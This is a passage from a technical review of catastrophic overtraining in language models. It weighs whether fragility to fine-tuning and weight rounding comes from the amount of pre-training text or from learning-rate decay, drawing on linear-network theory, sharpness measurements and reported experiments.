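where *D* is the number of pre-training tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *P* the number of bits per weight after rounding. Doubling the text multiplies the damage by about 1.4. Removing one bit multiplies it by about 5.4, roughly the same as pre-training on 28 times as much text.

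Past a certain token budget, the damage from rounding the weights grows faster than the base model improves, so extra pre-training makes the rounded model worse. As with noise, that budget depends on the size of the change. Kumar and colleagues calculate that with rounding to 8 bits, this reversal would appear only after training on an unrealistic amount of text. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, they estimate that the effects become noticeable at around 5 bits.

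The formula also suggests that larger models cannot take proportionally more pre-training. With these constants, a model with ten times as many parameters reaches its turning point after only about 2.2 times as many tokens. If fine-tuning followed the same rule, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model would reach its turning point at roughly 5 trillion tokens, instead of the 17.5 trillion that a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters gives. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the small models used to fit the formula, and it assumes that fine-tuning behaves like a different kind of change to the weights. Kumar and colleagues also warn that their constants depend on the architecture and the data.

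Watts and colleagues found the same pattern in their 60-million-parameter models. Rounding the weights to 4 bits added 0.14 to the loss of the model trained on 24 billion tokens, and much more to the loss of the models trained on the most tokens.

### Is rounding damage really caused by more text?

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025), by an independent team, disputes that explanation. The team rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and measured the percentage rise in loss.

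SmolLM3 kept a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens before the final decay. The damage from rounding its weights grew quickly at the start of training, then stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens until the learning rate began to fall, when it rose sharply. The model had seen over 3,000 tokens per parameter by then, so a very long pre-training run alone did not make it much more fragile to rounding.

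The team then trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. They produced several finished models by decaying the learning rate separately from different points in that run. Rounding to 4 bits did about the same damage to these models whether they had been trained on about 10 billion tokens or 100 billion.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated the experiment by Kumar and colleagues with two learning rate schedules. Under cosine decay, the damage grew with the token budget, as in the original. When the learning rate stayed constant until a late decay, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. Kumar and colleagues had checked their result with a linear decay, and the damage still grew. But a linear decay also lowers the learning rate throughout the run, so their check couldn't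 distinguish the effect of more text from the effect of more time at low learning rates.

Late decay doesn't always remove the trend. Watts and colleagues also used this schedule for some of their 60-million-parameter models, and rounding still hurt the longest-trained ones most. But those models again had lower peak learning rates, which Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found to increase the damage from rounding. Their own small models were trained on fewer tokens per parameter, about 625 at most for the 160-million-parameter one, so they could have missed a weak effect of the amount of text.

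This work challenges the link between damage and the amount of training text, but supports the link with curvature. In the 160-million-parameter model, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of curvature, stayed fairly level while the learning rate was constant and jumped as it decayed, closely following the damage from rounding. Rounding moved the weights further in models trained at higher learning rates, but did less damage because the loss around those weights was flatter.

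Later training can also make a model less fragile. SmolLM3 went through several more stages after its main pre-training, and researchers tested the effect of rounding its weights to 3 bits after each one. The damage fell after training on long documents, rose a lot after mid-training on reasoning, then fell again during fine-tuning.

Rounding the weights is only a proxy for further training, but forgetting follows a similar pattern in the same model family. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM checkpoints at high learning rates, forgetting rose sharply at exactly the point where the pre-training learning rate had begun to decay.

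## What can be proved about longer pre-training in simple networks?

The experiments suggest that longer pre-training makes models more fragile, but they can't show whether this has to happen. Springer and colleagues therefore studied a network simple enough to analyse exactly. They proved that, under certain conditions, longer pre-training eventually makes this network perform worse after its weights change. Continued pre-training on broad text breaks several of these conditions, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

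### A network that learns one feature at a time

The network takes in a list of *d* numbers and produces another. In pre-training, the correct output for an input *x* is *Ax*, where *A* is a fixed matrix, a square table of numbers. The network multiplies *x* by two matrices of its own, first *W*₂ and then *W*₁, so its output is *W*₁*W*₂*x*. Its loss is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *W*₁*W*₂ and those of *A*.

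Any matrix splits into pieces that each respond to one pattern in the input and produce one pattern in the output, with a certain strength. These strengths are the matrix's singular values, which Springer and colleagues call features. The patterns are at right angles to one another, so changing one piece doesn't affect the rest.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and properties such as moving or having petals. One piece covers what all four have in common. The next separates the animals from the plants, and weaker pieces separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

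Both layers start with tiny weights. If *a* is the true strength of a feature and *s* is the strength the network has learned so far, then during training

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 4s\,(a-s)$$

While *s* is tiny it barely grows, then it rises quickly and levels off at *a*. Saxe and colleagues worked out this S-shaped curve. Stronger features grow faster, so the network learns them first, and a feature half as strong takes about twice as long. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) proved in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* that, in the limit where the starting weights approach zero, the network learns the features in completely separate steps. A single-layer network would learn them all at about the same time.

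A network with *d* = 4 and features of strength 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 has a loss of 4² + 2² + 1² + 0.5² = 21.25 before training. Learning the features in turn lowers the loss to 5.25, 1.25, 0.25 and finally 0. Each feature takes twice as long to appear as the one before and reduces the loss by a quarter as much, so returns diminish much as they do in real pre-training.

### Why noise turns weak features into a liability

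Springer and colleagues applied their noise test to this network too, adding random numbers with variance γ² to every entry of both matrices. A learned feature of strength *a* has a weight of √*a* in each layer, so with noise *z*₁ and *z*₂ its strength becomes

$$(\sqrt{a}+z_1)(\sqrt{a}+z_2) = a + \sqrt{a}\,z_1 + \sqrt{a}\,z_2 + z_1z_2$$

The two middle terms each add *a*γ² to the average squared error. Noise does more damage to a stronger feature because the weight in each layer multiplies the noise in the other. In a network of width *d*, each feature's weights multiply *d* noisy entries per layer, so each learned feature adds 2*d*γ²*a* to the error. The last term adds *d*³γ⁴ in total, regardless of how many features the network has learned.

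Learning feature *n* removes an error of *aₙ*² and adds this noise cost, so the loss after noise changes by

$$2d\gamma^2 a_n - a_n^2 = a_n\,(2d\gamma^2 - a_n)$$

Learning a feature therefore does harm if its strength is below 2*d*γ². Because features arrive in order of decreasing strength, all the features after the first harmful one are harmful too. With γ² = 0.15 in the example, the threshold is 2 × 4 × 0.15 = 1.2:

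| Features learned | Newest feature | Loss without noise | Added by noise | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 21.25 | 1.44 | 22.69 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 5.25 | 6.24 | 11.49 | −11.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 8.64 | 9.89 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 9.84 | 10.09 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.44 | 10.44 | +0.35 |

The inflection point comes after the network learns the second feature. By then its loss has fallen by 94%, and the benefit of learning the remaining features is smaller than the harm from the fragility they add.

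This result is relevant to the dispute about learning-rate decay because the analysis assumes infinitely small training steps with no decay, and the network still becomes more sensitive with every feature it learns. Its curvature also rises, since the trace of the Hessian is 4*d* times the sum of the learned strengths. Longer training can therefore make a network more fragile even without learning-rate decay, though this doesn't show that longer training is the main cause of fragility in language models.

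The second layer is essential. With one layer, the noise would add the same amount to the loss at every stage, so longer training would always help.

### Fine-tuning on a second task

For fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues gave the network a second matrix to learn. It has the same input and output patterns as the first but different strengths. A feature's old strength is *a* and its new strength is *b*.

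A feature the network has learned moves from *a* to *b*. A feature it hasn't learned stays at zero, because the growth equation multiplies everything by the current strength *s*. After fine-tuning, each learned feature therefore adds (*b* − *a*)² to the loss on the old task, and each unlearned one still adds *a*².

The damage from fine-tuning is the sum of (*b* − *a*)² over the learned features. It grows with every additional feature, however slightly the two tasks differ. This is progressive sensitivity. For the longer-trained network to end up worse, the damage to a feature has to exceed the gain from having learned it:

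$$(b_n-a_n)^2 - a_n^2 = b_n\,(b_n-2a_n) > 0$$

The new strength must be more than twice the old one. Springer and colleagues require it to be more than four times the old one in their formal theorem, which leaves a margin for approximations such as finite batches and starting weights that aren't exactly zero.

A new task that only weakens a feature can't cause a reversal, because even erasing the feature would only return the network to where it was before learning it. The theorem is about features that overshoot, so it is narrower than the usual account of forgetting, in which features are erased.

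The theorem also can't explain why OLMo-1B got worse at following instructions. In this network, longer pre-training can hurt performance only on the old task. It always helps with the new task, because fine-tuning can adjust only the features the network already learned in pre-training.

### What regularization delays and what it costs

Developers can limit the damage with regularization, a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model. Springer and colleagues used it in their analysis in place of a lower learning rate. They added λ times the squared distance from the pre-trained network to the fine-tuning loss, so a learned feature stops partway between its old and new strengths:

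$$\frac{b+\lambda a}{1+\lambda}$$

The damage to each feature shrinks from (*b* − *a*)² to (*b* − *a*)²/(1 + λ)². A feature now does net harm only if its new strength is more than 2 + λ times the old one. Suppose the new task has strengths 5, 3, 2.5 and 2:

| Old strength | New strength | Change in old-task loss, no penalty | Change in old-task loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | −15 | −15.75 |
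| 2 | 3 | −3 | −3.75 |
| 1 | 2.5 | +1.25 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +2 | +0.31 |

The penalty moves the inflection point from the second feature to the third. For the fully pre-trained network, it also reduces the old-task loss after fine-tuning from 6.5 to about 1.6. But the new-task loss rises from 0 to about 1.6, because no feature reaches its new strength.

Springer and colleagues suggest that when the tasks are very different, a reversal may be inevitable even with regularization. In this example, though, any λ above 2 removes it. More generally, a strong enough penalty removes the reversal whenever the new task can strengthen a feature only by a limited factor. The network then learns less of the new task, so the developer still has to choose between learning it and keeping existing abilities.

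### What "inevitable" means here

Springer and colleagues describe catastrophic overtraining without regularization as inevitable. For fine-tuning, that conclusion depends on four main assumptions:

- The network is linear and has two layers.
- Both tasks use the same input and output patterns and differ only in strengths.
- Features that pre-training hasn't reached stay at zero during fine-tuning.
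- The tasks are misaligned, meaning that beyond some point in the order of learning, every feature is several times stronger in the new task than in the old one.

If all four assumptions hold, each feature learned beyond that point raises the old-task loss after fine-tuning. This result depends heavily on the fourth assumption, which is that all the later features will overshoot. "Inevitable" therefore doesn't mean that every model will undergo a reversal if pre-training goes on long enough.

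The noise result holds without the assumptions about a second task, but only if there is enough noise. In the example, if γ² were below 0.0625, even the weakest feature would be worth learning and the fully trained network would be best. The theorems also can't be used to calculate a number of tokens for a real model, because nobody knows how strong the features in ordinary text are.

### Why a real model may escape

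In the linear network, both tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution but require different outputs for the same input, so no setting of the weights can satisfy both. A language model can often avoid this conflict because the text usually shows whether it comes from a chemistry paper or a web forum, and the model can predict each accordingly.

In the linear network, replay that gives a share *p* of the loss to the old task has the same effect on learned features as a penalty with λ = *p*/(1 − *p*), so 1% replay would reduce the damage by only about 2%. In Bethune and colleagues' smallest language model, the same share cut the predicted damage from training on maths exercises by over 90%. The small amount of old text evidently helped that model keep both abilities, which the linear network cannot do.

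In the linear network, switching gradually to the new task would leave every learned feature at the same final strength as switching at once, but Patil and colleagues found that a gradual switch reduced the decline in OLMo-1B. The theorem's result also doesn't depend on the size of the fine-tuning steps, provided they are small enough, whereas forgetting in Rofin and colleagues' related model with diagonal layers depends on the learning rate.

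A real model may also store old abilities in patterns that the new task doesn't use. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the original one, tested whether this depends on how a model learns an ability. They mixed different amounts of music text into the pre-training of 135-million-parameter models, trained each model on music until it stopped improving, then fine-tuned it on chemistry. The models were about equally good at music before the chemistry training, but those that had seen more music during pre-training kept more of that ability afterwards.

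Feng and colleagues suggest that early exposure lets a model represent the ability in specialized features, which later training disturbs less. Their experiments don't measure those features directly, but they show that models that perform equally well before fine-tuning can differ greatly in how easily they lose the ability.

Other simple networks give different results. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) finds that two-layer networks learning two tasks in turn forget most when the tasks are moderately similar. In Springer and colleagues' network, by contrast, the damage keeps growing as the strengths move further apart. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) constructs two tasks on which a one-layer linear model forgets nothing but a two-layer linear network can.

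The starting weights also affect fine-tuning. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows that later tasks can overwrite earlier knowledge in two-layer linear networks for every setting of the starting weights it considers. But *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) found four kinds of fine-tuning behaviour in diagonal linear networks, depending on the starting weights. With smaller weights in the earlier layers, the network could both reuse its old features and refine them. Forgetting is common in these simple models, but how it depends on pre-training varies more from case to case.

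### Which assumptions continued pre-training breaks

No language model satisfies the assumption of linearity. Continued pre-training on broad text also violates the assumption of misalignment, because most of what helps a model predict the old text helps about equally with the new. If a feature's strength changes from 1 to 1.1, the damage is 0.01, whereas the gain from learning the feature was 1. In that case, the longer-trained model would forget slightly more but still end up better.

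Weak features are the most likely exception. A pattern that is rare in general web text, such as a point of Portuguese grammar, could easily be many times stronger in a specialized collection. Longer pre-training adds such weak features, so it could in principle cause a reversal on narrow text even if it caused none on broad text.

The assumption that unlearned features stay at zero is also doubtful when the second stage is long. The shorter-trained network avoids damage only because it can't learn the missing features during fine-tuning. The proof guarantees this by making the starting weights so small that those features can't grow noticeably within the available steps. With enough further training, the shorter-trained network in the example would learn them too. Its old-task loss would then rise from 3.25 to 6.5, the same as the longer-trained network's, and the reversal would disappear.

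Continued pre-training is usually far shorter than the original pre-training, but the growth equation suggests that the missing features may not need as long to appear the second time, because their growth rate is set by their strength in the new text. A feature ten times as strong in the new text would appear in about a tenth of the time. So the features that do the most harm in the theorem are also the ones a shorter-trained model would learn fastest.

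Nonlinear networks may be able to learn missing features even sooner. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) studies small networks that replace negative signals with zero. It proves that fine-tuning can teach such a network a feature absent from pre-training while preserving the useful features it already has. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the size of the input. A network that starts from random weights can fail to learn the same feature.

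## Is the cause the amount of text or the falling learning rate?

A longer pre-training run usually includes both more text and more steps at a low learning rate, and either could make a model fragile. Knowing which one is responsible matters because a developer can change the learning-rate schedule without giving up any text. Researchers who suspect the schedule start from the finding that the learning rate limits the curvature of the loss.

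### The edge of stability

In the earlier example of a model with one weight, the loss was ½*h*θ² and the gradient is therefore *h*θ. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the weight by the same factor:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta h\,\theta_t = (1-\eta h)\,\theta_t$$

If η*h* is below 2, the weight shrinks towards the minimum at zero. If it is above 2, each step overshoots so far that the weight lands further from the minimum than where it started. Training is therefore stable only where the curvature is below 2/η.

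In a network with many weights, training first becomes unstable in the direction where the loss curves most. Researchers often define sharpness as the curvature in that direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) shows that at a constant learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches a limit of about 2/η. The loss then keeps falling while the sharpness hovers near the limit. Lowering the learning rate partway through training made the sharpness immediately start rising again, until it reached the new, higher limit.

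With learning rates typical of language models, the limits would be:

> Learning rate 0.0003: 2 / 0.0003 ≈ 6,700
> Learning rate 0.00003: 2 / 0.00003 ≈ 67,000

Cutting the learning rate tenfold lets a model settle where the loss rises ten times as steeply. Moving the weights a given distance in the steepest direction could then do up to ten times as much damage.

The limit also suggests why re-warming is disruptive. A model with a sharpness of 20,000 would be stable at a learning rate of 0.00003 but not at 0.0003. If continued pre-training began at the higher rate, its steps would overshoot in the steepest directions and push the weights out of the region where pre-training left them.

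### Why language models follow this only loosely

The exact limit of 2/η applies to plain gradient descent on a fixed dataset. Language models train on small random batches and usually see each text once, so each step reduces the loss on different text. Optimizers such as AdamW also rescale the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, so a steep direction may get a smaller step than the learning rate alone implies. Rofin and colleagues note that there is no definitive proof that language models behave the same way.

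The limit also applies only to the steepest direction, whereas the damage from random noise depends on the curvature in all directions. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tracked the 25 largest eigenvalues in their 160-million-parameter model. Only the largest rose early in the constant phase, but all 25 rose when the learning rate fell. Decay seems to increase the curvature in many directions at once, which a limit on the steepest one does not explain by itself.

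### Sharpness in released models

Computing the largest eigenvalue for a model with billions of weights is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness from how much a model's predictions changed under noise:

$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta+\varepsilon}(x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *p* is the model's set of next-token probabilities for a text *x*, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 added to every weight, and the KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The team checked the estimate on a 14-million-parameter model, which was small enough for them to compute the true value, and found that the estimate and the true value rose and fell together across the model's checkpoints.

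They then applied the estimate to published checkpoints of five larger models, and sharpness grew during pre-training in all of them. This growth could have either cause, because under a cosine schedule the learning rate falls as the amount of text grows. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model, are more informative because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of the run. In both, sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

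SmolLM3's forgetting jumped at the same moment, and so did a measure of how far fine-tuning changed the model's internal features. To compute this measure, the team ran the same text through the base and fine-tuned models and recorded the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. In each model, they found the directions in which a layer's activations varied most, then took the average angle between the two sets of directions. An angle of zero means fine-tuning left those directions unchanged.

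For SmolLM3, this angle was about the same for every constant-phase checkpoint the team fine-tuned, even though the checkpoints were trillions of tokens apart. It was much larger for checkpoints from the decay phase. This is the best evidence against a simple effect of the amount of text, because most of the text had no visible effect on the angle. But it comes from a single model and from fine-tuning runs of only 500 steps.

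### Why larger steps move features further

To study how fine-tuning itself causes forgetting, Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters (OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-1B, Gemma 3 and Hubble) on Anthropic-HH. They tried a range of learning rates, each held constant after a short warm-up. They compared the runs at equal training loss, so that a run with a high rate would not look worse just because it had learned more of the new data. Higher learning rates still gave lower general scores and larger feature angles.

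The reason appears to be that doubling the length of a step roughly doubles the change in the features but less than doubles the progress on the new task. The team measured the model at points along each of the first 100 steps. The feature angle grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, while the loss on the new task fell by less and less.

The one-weight model shows the same trade-off. A step of size η moves the weight by η|*g*|, where *g* is the gradient, and lowers the loss by η*g*²(1 − η*h*/2). The movement needed for each unit of progress is therefore

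$$\frac{\eta|g|}{\eta g^2\,(1-\eta h/2)} = \frac{1}{|g|\,(1-\eta h/2)}$$

| Learning rate × curvature (η*h*) | Movement per unit of progress, compared with tiny steps |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 times |
| 1.0 | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 4 times |
| 1.9 | 20 times |

When the product of the learning rate and the curvature is 2, the edge of stability, the weight moves but makes no progress. Only this product matters, so doubling the curvature wastes as much movement as doubling the rate. Rofin and colleagues found a similar equivalence in OLMo. With the fine-tuning rate fixed, later, sharper checkpoints overshot more often and their features changed more per step, as they would at a higher rate.

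This argument is incomplete because movements in successive steps can cancel. With one weight, the extra movement only carries the weight back and forth across the minimum. To see whether extra movement can do lasting harm, the team used a diagonal linear network, in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights.

Their network had 100 features. It had learned features 23 to 66 in pre-training, and the new task needed features 0 to 45, so features 46 to 66 were useful only for the old task. The new task had fewer examples than the network had features, so many settings of the weights could fit the examples perfectly, including some that kept most of the old features.

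The team trained with small and large steps until the error on the new task was almost zero. With small steps, the weights ended near their starting point and kept many of the old features, while large steps shrank many of those features towards zero. Earlier theory suggests that large steps near the stability limit make this kind of network depend less on its starting weights. Among runs with the same learning rate, those that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more.

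The network shows how two models can learn a task equally well but forget different amounts. It also shows that a model can lose old features without lacking capacity, since solutions that kept them were available.

### Does the decay cause the sharpness?

Rofin and colleagues attribute catastrophic overtraining to learning-rate decay, but among their paper's limitations they say they "technically cannot claim causality". They link decay to sharpness based on earlier research and on the two rising at the same time in released models.

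They tested this directly with two copies of a late SmolLM3 checkpoint from the constant-learning-rate phase. They trained the first copy for 2,000 more steps at the same learning rate. For the second, they kept the rate constant for 1,000 steps and then lowered it to zero over the next 1,000. Sharpness followed almost the same path in both copies and, if anything, fell slightly, although it should have risen in the second.

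The team suggests that the test was too short or that changing the training text affected the result. The first explanation is plausible because the learning rate decayed over about 2 billion tokens in the test, compared with roughly a trillion in SmolLM3's own training. But the result is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which sharpness starts to rise as soon as the learning rate falls. If decay makes language models sharper, it probably does so only after many steps at a low rate.

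### Pre-training without any decay

A stronger test is to train whole models with and without decay on the same text. Yano and colleagues did this with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 350 and 500 billion tokens. The learning rate warmed up to 0.0003 in every run, and one model of each size stayed at that rate to the end. For the other models, the rate fell to either 10% of its peak or zero. It followed a cosine curve, fell linearly throughout, or fell linearly over only the last quarter of the run.

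The team fine-tuned every model on a newer version of the TULU instruction data, trying rates from 0.0000005 to 0.001 and keeping the one with the best AlpacaEval score. They then averaged AlpacaEval with MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Some models also went through mid-training first, after which the team used a wider set of tests. The table compares the model without decay with the best decayed model in each column:

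| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Test average before fine-tuning | Test average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion tokens | 0.071 worse | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B, 500 billion tokens | 0.127 worse | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, plus mid-training | 0.062 worse | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, plus mid-training | 0.102 worse | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 worse | −1.5 | +0.7 |
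| 1B, 2 trillion tokens plus mid-training | 0.055 worse | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six comparisons, the model without decay was worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards. In the rows with mid-training, that model had no decay in either stage. A gain of 0.3 points means little on its own, particularly since each model comes from one pre-training run, but gains in all six comparisons are harder to dismiss.

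Despite its higher average score, the 8B model trained without decay did worse on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge. After fine-tuning, it scored 42.7%, against 43.7% for the best decayed model. When the models had also been through mid-training, the gap was much larger, at 42.9% against 49.6%. The higher average from constant rates in that comparison came mainly from school maths and reading comprehension.

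Two of the mid-trained 8B models isolate the effect of decay particularly well. Both had the same constant-rate pre-training, and Yano and colleagues fine-tuned both at a rate of 0.000001. The only difference was whether the rate stayed constant or fell to zero during mid-training:

| Rate during mid-training | GSM8K maths before fine-tuning | GSM8K maths after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 52.8 | 54.7 |
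| Fell to zero | 53.9 | 34.5 |

The amount of text was identical, so it can't explain a 20-point gap. The prompts contained eight solved examples before fine-tuning and one afterwards, so some of the fall may reflect how well the decayed model performed with the shorter prompt. Both models in the equivalent 1B pair gained at least 6 points. Decay can evidently make a large difference, but it doesn't always do so.

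The team also measured sharpness in the 1B models, this time as the trace of the Hessian, and found it two to three times higher in models with decay. This is much less than the limit of 2/η would allow, which is a tenfold increase after a decay to 10% and an unlimited one after a decay to zero. The trace differs from the largest eigenvalue, but the result suggests that sharpness in these models did not simply rise with the limit.

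Across the seven schedules, sharper 1B models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71), but with only seven models this could be due to chance.

### Changing the length of the decay and the peak rate

Developers are unlikely to give up decay entirely, since it improves the base model. Watts and colleagues tested milder changes on 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens. They held the learning rate constant, then lowered it to a tenth of its peak over the last part of the run, varying the length of that part. They then fine-tuned the models on code with many settings and compared the trade-offs between learning and forgetting.

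Decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but the shortest decay tested, over the last 5%, gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning. All the models had read the same amount of text and finished at the same learning rate, so neither can explain the difference. They differed in how long the rate fell, about 10 billion tokens with the shortest decay and 38 billion with the 20% decay. This fits the idea that a model needs many steps at a low rate to become sharp.

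In a separate sweep with cosine schedules, every increase in the peak learning rate also improved the trade-off, even after higher peaks began to make the base model worse. The highest peak, 0.003, was ten times the one that gave the best base model. Rounding the weights to 4 bits also did the least damage at that peak. Higher peaks also gave lower curvature, as expected from the edge of stability.

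These sweeps show that the schedule affects forgetting when the amount of text is fixed, but they don't rule out that the amount of text also has an effect when the schedule is fixed.

### The case for the amount of text

Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, and all of them finished at a learning rate of zero. The models trained for longer were still more sensitive, so the final learning rate can't explain the difference.

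Time at low rates could still explain it. A cosine schedule stretches with the length of the run. With the 10% warm-up that the team used, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last 18% of training:

> 4-billion-token run: 0.18 × 4 billion ≈ 0.7 billion tokens at low rates
> 128-billion-token run: 0.18 × 128 billion ≈ 23 billion tokens at low rates

The longest run had 32 times as much text and also 32 times as many steps at low learning rates. If each low-rate step makes a model sharper, the extra steps alone could produce the pattern. The falling rate can't explain the pattern if what matters is the share of training spent at low rates, because that share was the same for every run. The sweep by Watts and colleagues doesn't settle which one matters, since changing the length of the decay in a run of fixed length changes both the number of low-rate steps and their share.

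Other evidence that the amount of text is the cause doesn't depend on learning-rate decay. The linear network described in the previous section becomes more sensitive with every feature it learns, even without decay. In the 160-million-parameter model that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained, the damage from rounding rose slightly while the learning rate was constant, but this rise was small compared with the jump during decay.

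The tables in Yano and colleagues contain another hint that the amount of text may matter, although the paper doesn't make this comparison. Of the 1B models trained without decay, the one trained on 2 trillion tokens had a test average 2.7 points higher before fine-tuning than the one trained on 350 billion. After fine-tuning, it scored lower on both MMLU (34.5% against 35.9%) and TruthfulQA (38.7% against 43.4%). Decay can't have caused this reversal, but the comparison is far from controlled. The longer run used batches four times as large, and its higher validation loss suggests that the training or test text had changed too.

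*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* covers a much wider range, from 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter. All its pre-training runs held the learning rate constant for most of training and then lowered it to zero. The optimizer whose models best withstood fine-tuning and noise still changed with the token budget. So the budget can affect fragility even when the learning rate is constant for most of training, although the experiments compared optimizers and weren't designed to measure the effect of decay.

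The two causes could also work together if further training tends to make the loss sharper and the learning rate limits how sharp it can get. At a constant rate, sharpness would rise early and then level off, so trillions of extra tokens would add little, as in SmolLM3. Lowering the rate would raise the limit, and a longer run at low rates would give the model more time to approach it. Fragility would then grow with the length of the run under a cosine schedule, as Springer and colleagues found. This explanation would reconcile most of the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

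### An experiment that would separate the two

The most useful experiment would start with one long run at a constant learning rate and save checkpoints at, say, 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens per parameter. From each checkpoint, researchers would make three base models: one with no decay, one with a decay lasting the same number of steps every time, and one with a decay lasting a fixed share of the run. They would then give all nine the same continued pre-training. The two explanations predict different results:

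| Cause of forgetting | No decay | Decay of fixed length | Decay as a fixed share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Grows with pre-training | Grows with pre-training | Grows with pre-training |
| Number of steps at low rates | Stays level | Higher, but stays level | Grows with pre-training |

Researchers would have to run the second stage at several learning rates for each model, because a sharper model may do best at a lower rate. They would then have to compare the trade-offs between learning and forgetting.

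Parts of this experiment already exist. For rounding, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues ran separate decays from one constant-rate run, and their results favour the learning rate as the cause. For fine-tuning, the SmolLM3 checkpoints from the constant phase provide the cases without decay, and the change in internal features stayed level across them. No one has yet decayed the learning rate from several of those checkpoints and then trained the resulting models on billions of tokens of new text.

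The compute required is considerable but not prohibitive. Rofin and colleagues needed more than 50 hours on four GPUs to train SmolLM3 on about 4 billion tokens. At that speed, decaying the learning rate over 100 billion tokens would take at least 5,000 GPU-hours for each checkpoint, before any continued pre-training.

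## Do heavily trained models also learn less from further pre-training?

A model could keep all its abilities on the old kind of text and still learn slowly from the new text. If heavy pre-training reduces how much a model learns, further training would bring little benefit even when it causes no forgetting.

### Ossification and loss of plasticity

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) compared models trained only on Python code with models trained first on ordinary text. Pre-training helped a lot when there was little code. A pre-trained model with 40 million parameters needed only 300,000 characters of Python to match one trained from random weights on roughly a thousand times as much.

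The smallest models, with about 1 million parameters, did better from scratch than with pre-training once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Small pre-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the code that a model of their size needs to get within 1% of its best loss. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as if pre-training had hardened the weights. But they had done little tuning for the second stage, and they warned that large models might behave differently. They also didn't vary the length of pre-training, so their result doesn't show whether longer pre-training makes ossification worse.

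*Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) reports a similar reversal outside language. On one set of molecules, a pre-trained network performed worse than one without pre-training when both were trained on more than about 40,000 examples.

A network that has trained for a long time can also become worse at learning from new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. Researchers had studied it mostly in small networks and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and its training data keep changing. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports it in GPT-style models with more than 100 million parameters, including some trained on a fixed mixture of languages. Larger models lost plasticity later, but size did not prevent the loss.

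### A formula for shrinking gains

In *From Acceleration to Saturation*, Liew and Kato (2025, revised 2026) measured how the gain from further pre-training depends on the length of the first pre-training. They ran more than 450 training runs on models with 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They pre-trained each model on *D*₁ tokens of web text, trained it further on *D*₂ tokens of code or mathematics, and measured its loss on unseen text from the same domain as the second stage. In the main experiments, they returned the learning rate to its original peak for the second stage and then decayed it again.

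This formula fitted the results best:

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1} + E$$

*E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and *A* sets the scale of the rest. The factor with α₁ represents how much earlier training on web text lowers the loss at the start of the second stage. The exponent α₂ sets how quickly new text reduces the loss. α₃ makes that reduction slower as the first stage gets longer, an effect the researchers call saturation.

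For code and a model with 0.1 billion parameters, they report α₁ = 0.106, α₂ = 0.146 and α₃ = 0.004. The net exponent on *D*₂ is then:

> After 1 billion tokens of web text: 0.146 − 0.004 × 20.7 ≈ 0.063
> After 9 billion tokens of web text: 0.146 − 0.004 × 22.9 ≈ 0.054

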